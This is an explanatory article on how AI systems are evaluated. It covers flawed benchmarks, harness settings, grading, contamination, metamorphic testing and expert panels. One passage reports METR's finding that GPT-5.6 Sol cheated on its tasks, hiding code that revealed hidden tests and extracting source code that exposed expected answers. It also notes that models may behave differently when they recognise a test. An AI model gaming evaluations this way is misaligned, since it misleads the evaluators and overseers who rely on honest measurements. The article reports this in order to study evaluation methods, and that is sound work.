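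The 59.4% is a share of the difficult problems, not of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, so if no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Much of this apparent slowdown in AI may have been due to models running out of sound problems to solve. SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to fix an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. In 2024, engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original, three engineers to a problem, to select the 500.

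OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed 200 of them, while a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has retracted its recommendation.

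A model that scored 80.3% on such a benchmark could have passed anywhere from 72% to 100% of the sound tasks. If all the broken tasks were impossible to pass, nobody could score above 70%. The model passed 587 tasks, and only about 512 are sound, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones even if it passed every sound one. If it passed all 219 broken tasks, it passed only 368 sound ones, which is 72%. The table repeats the calculation for the agents' and the engineers' counts.

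| Broken tasks | Highest score if none of them can be passed | Broken tasks passed, at least | Possible score on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (agents and researcher) | 72.6% | 56 | 73–100% |
| 219 (about 30%) | 70.0% | 75 | 72–100% |
| 249 (engineers) | 65.9% | 105 | 70–100% |

Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all 69, at least 36 of its other passes came from tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions. On those tasks, it may have guessed the missing requirement or seen the original fix during training. The engineers looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

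Benchmarks of very hard mathematics problems can also contain many errors. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains original problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

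Epoch AI reported that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed much the same, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied. The article gives GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier as about 35% before the update and 72.5% after it, and attributes the rise mostly to the corrections. The corrections can't explain all of it, though. A score of 35% on the original 50 problems means about 18 solved. Solving all 12 corrected problems as well would give GPT-5.5 at most 30 of the remaining 43, or 70%, so some of the rise probably comes from chance or from differences between the test runs.

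### Choosing the harness and running the model

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
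|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, and it shortens long histories by compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

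OpenAI had complained about this two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI said the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again before each move, with fewer and fewer of its earlier moves in view. Changing both settings raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

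The right harness depends on the question. ARC Prize now reports results from both, using the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. OpenAI's objection to the Standard harness is fair, although the company has a commercial interest in the Provider Adapter because the settings belong to a service it sells. People who use the model in OpenAI's products get those settings, and a harness that treats every model alike can still handicap one trained to rely on its earlier reasoning.

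Comparing scores across harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

Whoever runs the test also chooses how much reasoning the model may do. In the Standard harness, this choice changed Astra's score by 45 points, though the model scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. The percentage measures how efficiently a player acts compared with a human baseline, not the share of games solved. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones.

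### Grading the answers

Exact matching is the most common way to grade. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks use it for at least some tasks. It is quick and consistent, but it doesn't check how the model reached its answer. A FrontierMath problem, for instance, tests mathematics only if its answer is hard to guess. A contributor to the benchmark wrote, in a comment on the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, that its problems vary greatly in how easy their answers are to guess.

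METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports scores as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes 50% of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving the model over 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day, and recording how consistently it completes each one. Cheating makes grading these tasks much harder.

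In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured result depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

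| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a buyer, who wants the task done properly, but it may understate ability, since the model might have solved some tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success credits the model for finding bugs, which is a real skill but not the one being measured. Discarding the attempts avoids choosing between the two, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the upper end of the interval came out at 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

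METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and scores OpenAI had supplied from other benchmarks to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of this grading problem may come from the harness. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in other ways too.

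### Combining the grades

Benchmarks usually combine grades by averaging them, which gives every task the same weight. Suppose the medical chatbot answers 95% of questions about common complaints correctly but only 45% of questions about dangerous combinations of medicines. If the second kind makes up a tenth of the benchmark, the overall score is 90%. A reader who sees only that score can't tell that the chatbot gets more than half of the questions about dangerous combinations wrong.

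Bean and colleagues recommend a separate score for each component of an ability. Indices that merge many benchmarks should likewise report each benchmark's score separately. GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, but a company that wants a model for programming needs the scores on programming tasks, which a single overall ranking would not show.

### Contamination

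A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or answers appear in a model's training data. Contamination is hard to avoid when the tasks come from public sources, because developers train models on much of the public internet.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that its reviewers had thought almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per problem, trying to get them to recite the task or the fix. A judge model rated how much new detail the models revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced specific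 details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, produced the exact change the human programmer had made.

If a model recites the answer to a benchmark task, that is strong evidence that the task was in its training data. A model that can't recite the answer on request may still have benefited from training on the task. Testing for recitation also doesn't show how many points contamination added to a score.

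Testers can estimate how much contamination has raised a benchmark score by writing new tasks of the same kind. Scores on GSM8K drop significantly when models get new but similar questions, which Bean and colleagues see as a likely sign of contamination. They also recommend adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can use to filter the benchmark out of their training data. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on a document that contained it.

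In September 2026, Epoch AI announced a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that had no known solution as of August. A model whose training data ends before then can't have learned a solution from it. For later models, Epoch AI can remove the problems that were solved before the models' training data ended and compare the models on the rest. However, the benchmark shrinks with every published solution, and a smaller set gives wider error bars.

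A benchmark can lose its value even if no model sees the answers. Developers keep the techniques that raise a popular score and drop those that don't, so over time their models become suited to that benchmark in particular. Bean and colleagues compare this to reusing the same validation data too often.

Keeping the tasks secret helps keep them out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, and errors in the rest went uncorrected until it reviewed them itself. Secrecy is not always complete. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. One alternative is to pay experts to write private tasks and grade the answers, which costs much more.

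### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. When Astra is tested on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness, five levels of reasoning effort all score between 98.0% and 99.9%, and "high" beats "max", so the benchmark can no longer show whether more reasoning helps. With the Standard harness, the same levels range from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a better model could still score much higher.

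A benchmark with faulty tasks saturates sooner, because the highest score possible without contamination is below 100%. A team that doesn't know this may spend months on problems that have no acceptable solution. Contamination can push scores above that maximum, as the 31 near-impossible problems suggest, so models can seem to keep improving after the benchmark has stopped measuring progress.

AI can saturate a benchmark without mastering the ability the benchmark is named after. ARC Prize regards Astra's result as a major advance but doesn't claim that the model is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the capacity to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in life.

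### What a score supports

Benchmarks are still useful because they are cheaper than most other evidence and can be repeated. A run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, far less than a clinical trial or 275 million miles of driving. Before comparing models on SWE-bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety checked its set-up by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In the process, it found and fixed several faults in the testing software.

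The audits count partly in favour of benchmarks. Reviewers could find the bad tests in SWE-bench because its tasks and tests are fixed and on record, whereas they couldn't audit someone's informal impression of a model in the same way. Better models also make audits easier, since they can inspect thousands of tests and attempted solutions. Epoch AI's experience suggests that a benchmark can rank models fairly well even when its absolute scores are badly wrong. But this holds only if the errors affect all models about equally. Contamination often doesn't, because one developer may have trained on the answers and another may not have.

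Benchmark scores support comparisons between systems only on the tasks tested and in the harness used. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness is well established. The broader claim that Astra is better at learning unfamiliar tasks depends on how well the ARC-AGI-3 games measure that ability. Showing that it can handle a particular company's accounting software would require a test on that software.

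A score also does not indicate how high is high enough. A mistake by a program that recommends films matters much less than one by the medical chatbot, so it would be odd to require the same score from both. *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (ISO/IEC TR 42106, July 2026), a technical report, surveys ways of grading benchmarks by a system's complexity and context of use, with the stated aim of examining whether this is feasible. For now, a hospital buying a chatbot has to set its own threshold, preferably by testing the chatbot on questions from its own patients in the harness it will use.

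## Metamorphic testing, which compares a system's answers with each other

A benchmark needs a correct answer, or a correct test, for every task, and writing these takes a lot of work and is error-prone. Metamorphic testing works without them. The tester gives the system two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are consistent.

The usual example is a program that computes the sine of an angle. A tester may not know the sine of 1.2 radians, but can rely on the fact that sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x. The tester therefore runs the program on 1.2 and then on π − 1.2, which is about 1.94. If the program returns 0.932 for the first and 0.951 for the second, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester has found a fault without looking up either value.

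Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed the method as a way to learn more from tests a program has already passed. In one example, a program looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list, with a planted bug that makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly finds 25 in sixth place. The next tests use that result to check the numbers on either side, 18 and 40, which the program should find in fifth and seventh place, but it reports that neither is in the list.

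Another example is a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. It has no practical test oracle because checking that no shorter route exists is hard. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A.

### The procedure

The tester changes a source input to make a follow-up input, then checks whether the two outputs satisfy a rule called the metamorphic relation. According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), the relation has to be a necessary property, meaning one that every correct system has. A violation therefore reveals a fault, but a pass doesn't show that either output is right.

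Suppose testers want to check the medical chatbot. They first choose a relation, in this case that rewording a question must not change whether the chatbot tells the user to see a doctor. They collect 1,000 real questions, paraphrase each one, and run the chatbot on both versions. A program compares the advice in each pair and lists the conflicts. Somebody then reads the conflicting pairs and diagnoses the cause. The chatbot may be at fault, but the paraphrase may also have changed the question's meaning, or the program may have misclassified an answer.

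Finding the cause of a failed test is harder in a language model than in conventional software, where the failure often leads to a particular line of code. Terragni (2026) notes in *From Untestable to Testable* that the cause may lie in billions of parameters trained on data the tester never saw. The developers can still reword the chatbot's instructions, filter its answers or train it further without knowing exactly what went wrong.

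The method's main attraction is that testers can use one relation to check millions of inputs without labelling any of them. Terragni suggests running the same relations after every change to the model or its instructions and watching for a rise in the failure rate. Some false alarms are tolerable here, because they should occur at about the same rate before and after the change.

### Three kinds of relation

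Some metamorphic relations require the output to stay the same when the input changes. A slightly darkened photograph of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian, so an image classifier should give it the same label. Local robustness is a relation of this kind, and a verifier can prove it for a whole region of inputs. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) applies the idea to language models that work with documents, whose results should not change when a document is saved in a different file format.

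**The output must change in a known direction.** If a tester adds a sentence of praise to a film review, a sentiment-rating program should rate the review as more positive. For the medical chatbot, the source question might be whether to take ibuprofen for a headache, and the follow-up might add that the user takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The answer must then become more cautious, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding.

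**The output must change by a known amount.** *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the example sin(−x) = −sin(x), where changing the input's sign changes the output's sign. If a medicine's dose is proportional to body weight, the chatbot should double the dose when a child's weight goes from 10 to 20 kg. This relation holds only until the dose reaches the medicine's permitted maximum.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports 191 relations, found by searching the literature on language software, in 44 papers. Most require the output to stay the same, probably because such relations are the easiest to think of. For software agents, which carry out tasks with tools, Zheng and colleagues describe relations that compare the results of the agent's actions instead of its words. For example, two wordings of a request to move a meeting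 should produce the same calendar entry, even if the agent takes different steps.

### Steering in fog and rain

*DeepTest* (2017) applied metamorphic testing to three neural networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public contest to steer a car from camera images. Fog, rain or a slightly blurred lens should not change the steering angle much, so *DeepTest* added such effects to road photographs and looked for large changes in the angle.

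Requiring identical angles would have flagged many harmless differences, because a car can safely steer a little more or less. The team instead counted a test as failed if the squared error on the altered image was more than λ times the network's average squared error on the original images. They measured both errors against human-labelled angles, so their relation still needs an oracle for the original photographs, but one label serves for every altered version of a photograph.

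With λ = 5, a test fails when the error is more than about 2.2 times the network's typical error. DeepTest reported 6,339 failures at this setting, and when the team checked them by hand, they judged 130, or about 2%, to be false alarms. The number of failures depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Simple changes (blur, brightness and others) | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
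| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

The total is also a poor measure of how many different faults there are. One network's failures in fog make up 4,112 of the 6,339, and these may well come from a single weakness.

The failures were useful for training. The team retrained one network on two thirds of the foggy and rainy images and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But the same software generated the fog in the training and test images, so the improvement may not carry over to real fog.

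### Lidar noise in Baidu's Apollo

Apollo is driving software for real vehicles, made by the Chinese company Baidu. In 2018, researchers tested the part that detects obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Apollo discards lidar points outside the drivable area and then looks for obstacles among the rest. A few stray points outside that area, from dust or an insect for example, should therefore never make an obstacle on the road disappear.

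The researchers took 1,000 recorded frames for each experiment, added random points outside the drivable area, and counted the obstacles Apollo detected before and after. A frame normally has more than 100,000 points. Apollo detected fewer obstacles in 27 of the 1,000 frames with 10 extra points, in 121 with 100, and in 335 with 1,000. In one frame, adding 10 points made Apollo stop detecting a pedestrian. Baidu confirmed the error nine days after the researchers reported it.

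Counting obstacles could understate the rate at which Apollo loses them, because the count stays the same if it loses a pedestrian and detects a car that isn't there. The researchers also didn't test the stage that tracks objects from one frame to the next, which might make up for a pedestrian missing from a single frame. The experiment established a serious fault in detection, but it is unknown how often that fault would cause a car to hit somebody.

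Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, found a similar weakness in the software's camera module, which detected obstacles inconsistently when the brightness changed in parts of the scene.

### Half a million tests of language models

Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 metamorphic tests on the language models GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. They applied 36 metamorphic relations to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things in a text. For each task, they took 1,000 source inputs from a public data set. They used ordinary programs to make simple changes to these inputs, such as typing errors, and Hermes 2 to make harder ones, such as paraphrases.

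The models violated the relations in 18% of the tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%. All three models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but the study's findings about the method are still relevant. The violation rate ranged from 0% for some relations to 80% for one that swaps the two parties in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child. The average therefore depends on which relations the testers include. It also doesn't show how often the models fail in use, because real users may rarely write anything like the altered inputs.

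Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 of the violations by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults. The rest were false alarms, most often because the change to the input had altered its meaning or made it unreadable. In one test, a question about the capital of Chile became a question about its "apitpul". In other cases, the comparison program failed to recognise that two answers meant the same thing, or both answers were correct. Charles II, for example, was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

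The false alarm rates that Cho and colleagues collected from earlier studies of language software range from 0% to 57%, so 38% is not unusual. DeepTest's 2% is much lower, partly because adding fog to a photograph doesn't move the road, and partly because the team allowed a large error, which also hides smaller faults. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) examines another way to reduce false alarms, which is to check that each follow-up input still has the intended meaning.

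Language models can also propose relations, but somebody has to check them. In one study described by Zheng and colleagues, a language model found all 44 relations that experts had identified for a thermal-hydraulic safety design program, plus 24 more. In other studies, many of the proposed relations were vague or wrong. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a relation for software that reads YAML, a text format often used for settings. The relation didn't hold for one way of writing blocks of text, so it raised false alarms. When the researchers told ChatGPT the cause and gave it an example, its correction mostly removed the false alarms that resembled the example.

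### Answers that change when the question doesn't

A chatbot's answers vary from run to run, so a conflict between two answers may not be caused by the change in wording. Zheng and colleagues found that many studies run each input only once or a few times, and they call for repeated runs and statistical tests.

Suppose the testers paraphrase 1,000 medical questions and the chatbot's advice changes for 60 of them. They then repeat the original questions word for word, and the advice changes for 40. The paraphrasing therefore accounts for only about 20 of the 60 changes.

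The 2-point difference is uncertain. If the two results came from separate sets of questions, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.1 to 3.9 points. But the testers used the same questions for both, so they can compare the results question by question. Suppose the advice for 25 questions changed in both comparisons. Then 35 changed only after the paraphrase and 15 only after the repeat, and the interval narrows to 0.6–3.4 points.

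Simple subtraction can also hide an effect. Suppose the chatbot tells a user to see a doctor in half of its runs with the original wording and in every run with the paraphrase. Two runs with the original wording disagree half the time. A run with the original and a run with the paraphrase also disagree half the time, so the subtraction gives zero even though the paraphrase doubles how often the chatbot gives that advice.

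Testers can avoid this by repeating the paraphrased question as well, and subtracting the average of the two repeat rates. Let p be the probability of "see a doctor" with the original wording and q the probability with the paraphrase. The result is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

This is zero only if the paraphrase makes no difference. In the example it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. For the 1,000 questions, the figure of 2 points is right if repeating the paraphrases also changes 4% of the answers.

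One of the 36 relations tested by Cho and colleagues leaves the input unchanged, so it measures how often the models' answers vary when a question is simply repeated. The models violated it in 10% of 11,206 tests. Paraphrasing led to violations in 17% of tests, roughly 7 points more. Changing the capital letters in a question led to violations in 10%, the same rate as repeating it. These comparisons are rough because the relations cover the four tasks in different proportions, but they suggest that ordinary variation explains a good part of the overall violation rate of 18%.

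Cho and colleagues are less worried about randomness. They reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, which is good evidence that most of the violations are repeatable. But the other 38% failed in five runs or fewer. They also did not rerun the tests that had passed, so the count leaves out violations that by chance did not appear the first time.

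With the random choice of words turned off, answers can still vary because of the hardware and software that run the model, according to Zheng and colleagues. If the product uses random choice, testing without it also means testing a different system from the one people use.

### Systems that are consistently wrong

*About "Metamorphic Testing" (property based tests)*, a post on a forum for Fortran programmers, points out that a program that returns 0 for every angle satisfies sin(π − x) = sin(x). Similarly, a chatbot that gives the same dangerous advice however the user words the question passes every paraphrase test.

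Cho and colleagues could measure how often metamorphic testing misses errors because their data sets included correct answers. The model answered the source input incorrectly in about 37% of tests. The relations flagged the error in about 10% of all tests and missed it in about 27%, because a model that gets the source input wrong often makes the same mistake on the follow-up. Some answers counted as wrong were acceptable but not listed in the data sets, so the true share of missed errors may be somewhat different.

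Checking the relations also revealed problems that the labels did not. In about 11% of tests, the answer to the source input was right but the relation failed, usually because something was wrong with the answer to the follow-up input. A team that can get some labelled questions should therefore use both methods.

The choice of relations determines which faults a tester can find. A test that darkens photographs won't reveal that the braking network receives its images half a second late. Paraphrasing a question won't reveal that the chatbot ignores the user's medicines, but adding that the user takes warfarin might.

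### Judging relations with seeded faults

To find out how good a set of relations is, testers can plant faults in a working system and count how many the relations catch. Chen and colleagues planted bugs in this way to illustrate their original proposal. Here are five faults planted in a sine program, with the result of testing each against three relations:

| Planted fault | sin(π − x) = sin(x) | sin(−x) = −sin(x) | sin²(x) + sin²(x + π/2) = 1 |
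|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 0 | missed | missed | caught |
| Returns the cosine | caught | caught | missed |
| Treats the angle as degrees | caught | missed | caught |
| Returns twice the sine | missed | missed | caught |
| Returns the sine with the wrong sign | missed | missed | missed |

The three relations together catch four of the five faults, missing only the wrong sign. The first and third catch the same four on their own, so a tester short of time could drop the second, at least for faults like these. A single test with a known answer, sin(π/2) = 1, would catch all five, which is a good reason to keep a few known answers even when most inputs have none.

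A neural network's behaviour is learned in training rather than written line by line in code, so testers can plant a fault by damaging the training. For example, they might train a copy of the braking network without any night-time photographs and see whether the relation about darker pictures exposes the weakness.

The share of seeded faults caught is informative only if the seeded faults resemble real ones. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) uses faults written by several language models, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, and checks a fifth of the faults by hand. It warns that the models may all overlook the same kinds of fault because their training data overlap.

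## Expert review and comparison with human performance

A chatbot that gives the same wrong advice every time can pass metamorphic tests, and many medical questions have no answer key to check the advice against. A developer can instead ask experts to judge the answers. Their judgement then serves as the test oracle, so the developer needs to know how reliable it is.

### Setting up a panel

A hospital that wants doctors to judge 1,000 of the medical chatbot's answers should choose doctors who treat the complaints in question and have no stake in the product. For *GDPval*, a test of AI on professional work, OpenAI's Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people with at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz.

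The doctors shouldn't know who wrote each answer, so the hospital mixes in answers from other doctors and gives all the answers the same layout. The answers often still contain clues to who wrote them. The graders in GDPval saw unlabelled work, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The hospital can ask its doctors afterwards to guess who wrote each answer and check whether they do better than chance.

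Each doctor should mark alone before any discussion. Otherwise a confident colleague may sway the others, and three marks then amount to one opinion.

The hospital also needs to set a rule for resolving disagreements before marking starts. Suppose three doctors each catch 80% of dangerous answers, wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and make mistakes independently.

| Reject an answer if | Dangerous answers rejected | Safe answers rejected |
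|---|---|---|
| At least one doctor flags it | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| At least two flag it | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three flag it | 51.2% | 0.01% |

The first rule suits dangerous errors, and a majority is enough for questions of style. Doctors tend to miss the same subtle drug interactions, so the first two rules will catch fewer dangerous answers than the table suggests.

To estimate how many dangerous answers the doctors miss, the hospital can plant some that it knows are dangerous. If the doctors catch 30 of 40 planted answers and find 12 dangerous ones among the chatbot's own, the best estimate is that the chatbot gave 16 dangerous answers. This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

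### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric lists what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, with points for each item. For the user on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen for a headache, the rubric might give 10 points for a warning about bleeding, 5 for asking about other medicines and 3 for suggesting a safer painkiller, and subtract 8 for recommending a dose of ibuprofen. An answer that gives the warning and suggests a safer painkiller earns 13 of 18 points, or 72%. An answer that asks about other medicines and suggests a safer painkiller, but also recommends a dose of ibuprofen, scores zero because the penalty cancels the 8 points it earned.

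OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores models on 5,000 health conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. The average score of the best models doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

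*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reports results on a newer version, HealthBench Professional. Astra scored 63.4%, compared with 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, presumably because a longer answer has more chances to earn points. Astra may have lost the remaining points for leaving out a courtesy or for missing a heart attack, so the score doesn't show what share of its answers were safe.

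Rubrics make marking more consistent, but they move much of the judgement to the people who write them. If the writers forget a danger, every marker who follows the rubric will ignore it. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, which covers finance and law, therefore had a separate group of experts check its criteria. They agreed on the criteria's clarity and validity 93.9% of the time.

### Cohen's kappa

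Two reviewers who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let pₒ be the share of answers on which they agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two doctors each accept 90% of a chatbot's answers and agree on 85%. By chance, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), which is only 0.17.

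It is so low because the two doctors mostly disagree about which answers are bad. Out of 1,000 answers, each doctor rejects 100, but only 25 of these are the same answers, and chance alone would give 10. Almost all of the doctors' 85% agreement comes from answers that both accepted.

Peer review of scientific papers has a similar problem. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021. As Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about 25% of the papers. Chance agreement is then 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%, and kappa is about 0.33.

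Kappa also depends on the mix of answers. If the two doctors had each accepted half of the answers and still agreed on 85%, kappa would be 0.70. A developer should therefore publish the counts along with kappa, and shouldn't compare kappas from samples with very different shares of bad answers. If both doctors accept everything, pₑ is 1, so kappa is undefined, and the sample doesn't show whether they can recognise a bad answer.

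Patwardhan and colleagues report plain agreement instead. A grader's verdict counts as 1 if the model's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the professional's was better, and the agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. By this measure, agreement between human experts was 71%. The GDPval paper considers kappa less suitable for ordered scores, but weighted kappa can give the same partial credit. If graders chose "model", "tie" and "professional" at random 40%, 20% and 40% of the time, their agreement would be 52%. On that assumption, weighted kappa is about 0.40.

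### Ranking AI work against professional work

The published part of GDPval has 220 tasks, such as writing a legal memo or redesigning a factory layout, from 44 occupations. A professional supplied each task and a finished piece of work for it. Experts in the same occupation then compared that work with a model's version. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 judgements per model.

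Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, both later models. These percentages include ties, so they don't show how often a model did better than the professional.

The newest models don't always rate highest. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, runs its own adaptation of GDPval and calculates Elo ratings from paired comparisons. GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra may have rated lower partly because it took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45.

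A win in an expert comparison means that the expert preferred the work, which may still be incorrect. The Decoder (2025), a news site, points out that neat formatting can raise a model's score even when its content is no better, and that this advantage disappears in plain text.

Win rates also don't measure how serious the failures are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", for work such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new experts preferred the model's version. They would presumably have reversed some of the model's wins too.

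GDPval tasks are also better specified than most jobs, because the prompt includes all the necessary background. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. GDPx, a later test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes models search for the background themselves. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed only 12% of the work.

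### Reviewers who have already answered the question

Research is harder to grade than most professional work because few people know the question well. Kirgis and colleagues turned to researchers who had spent months on two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One submission was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in tables of data since a model was trained. For each question, an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to write a paper. One of the human paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a conference.

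Both authors rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But they abandoned their best ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and presented the failures as general findings. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

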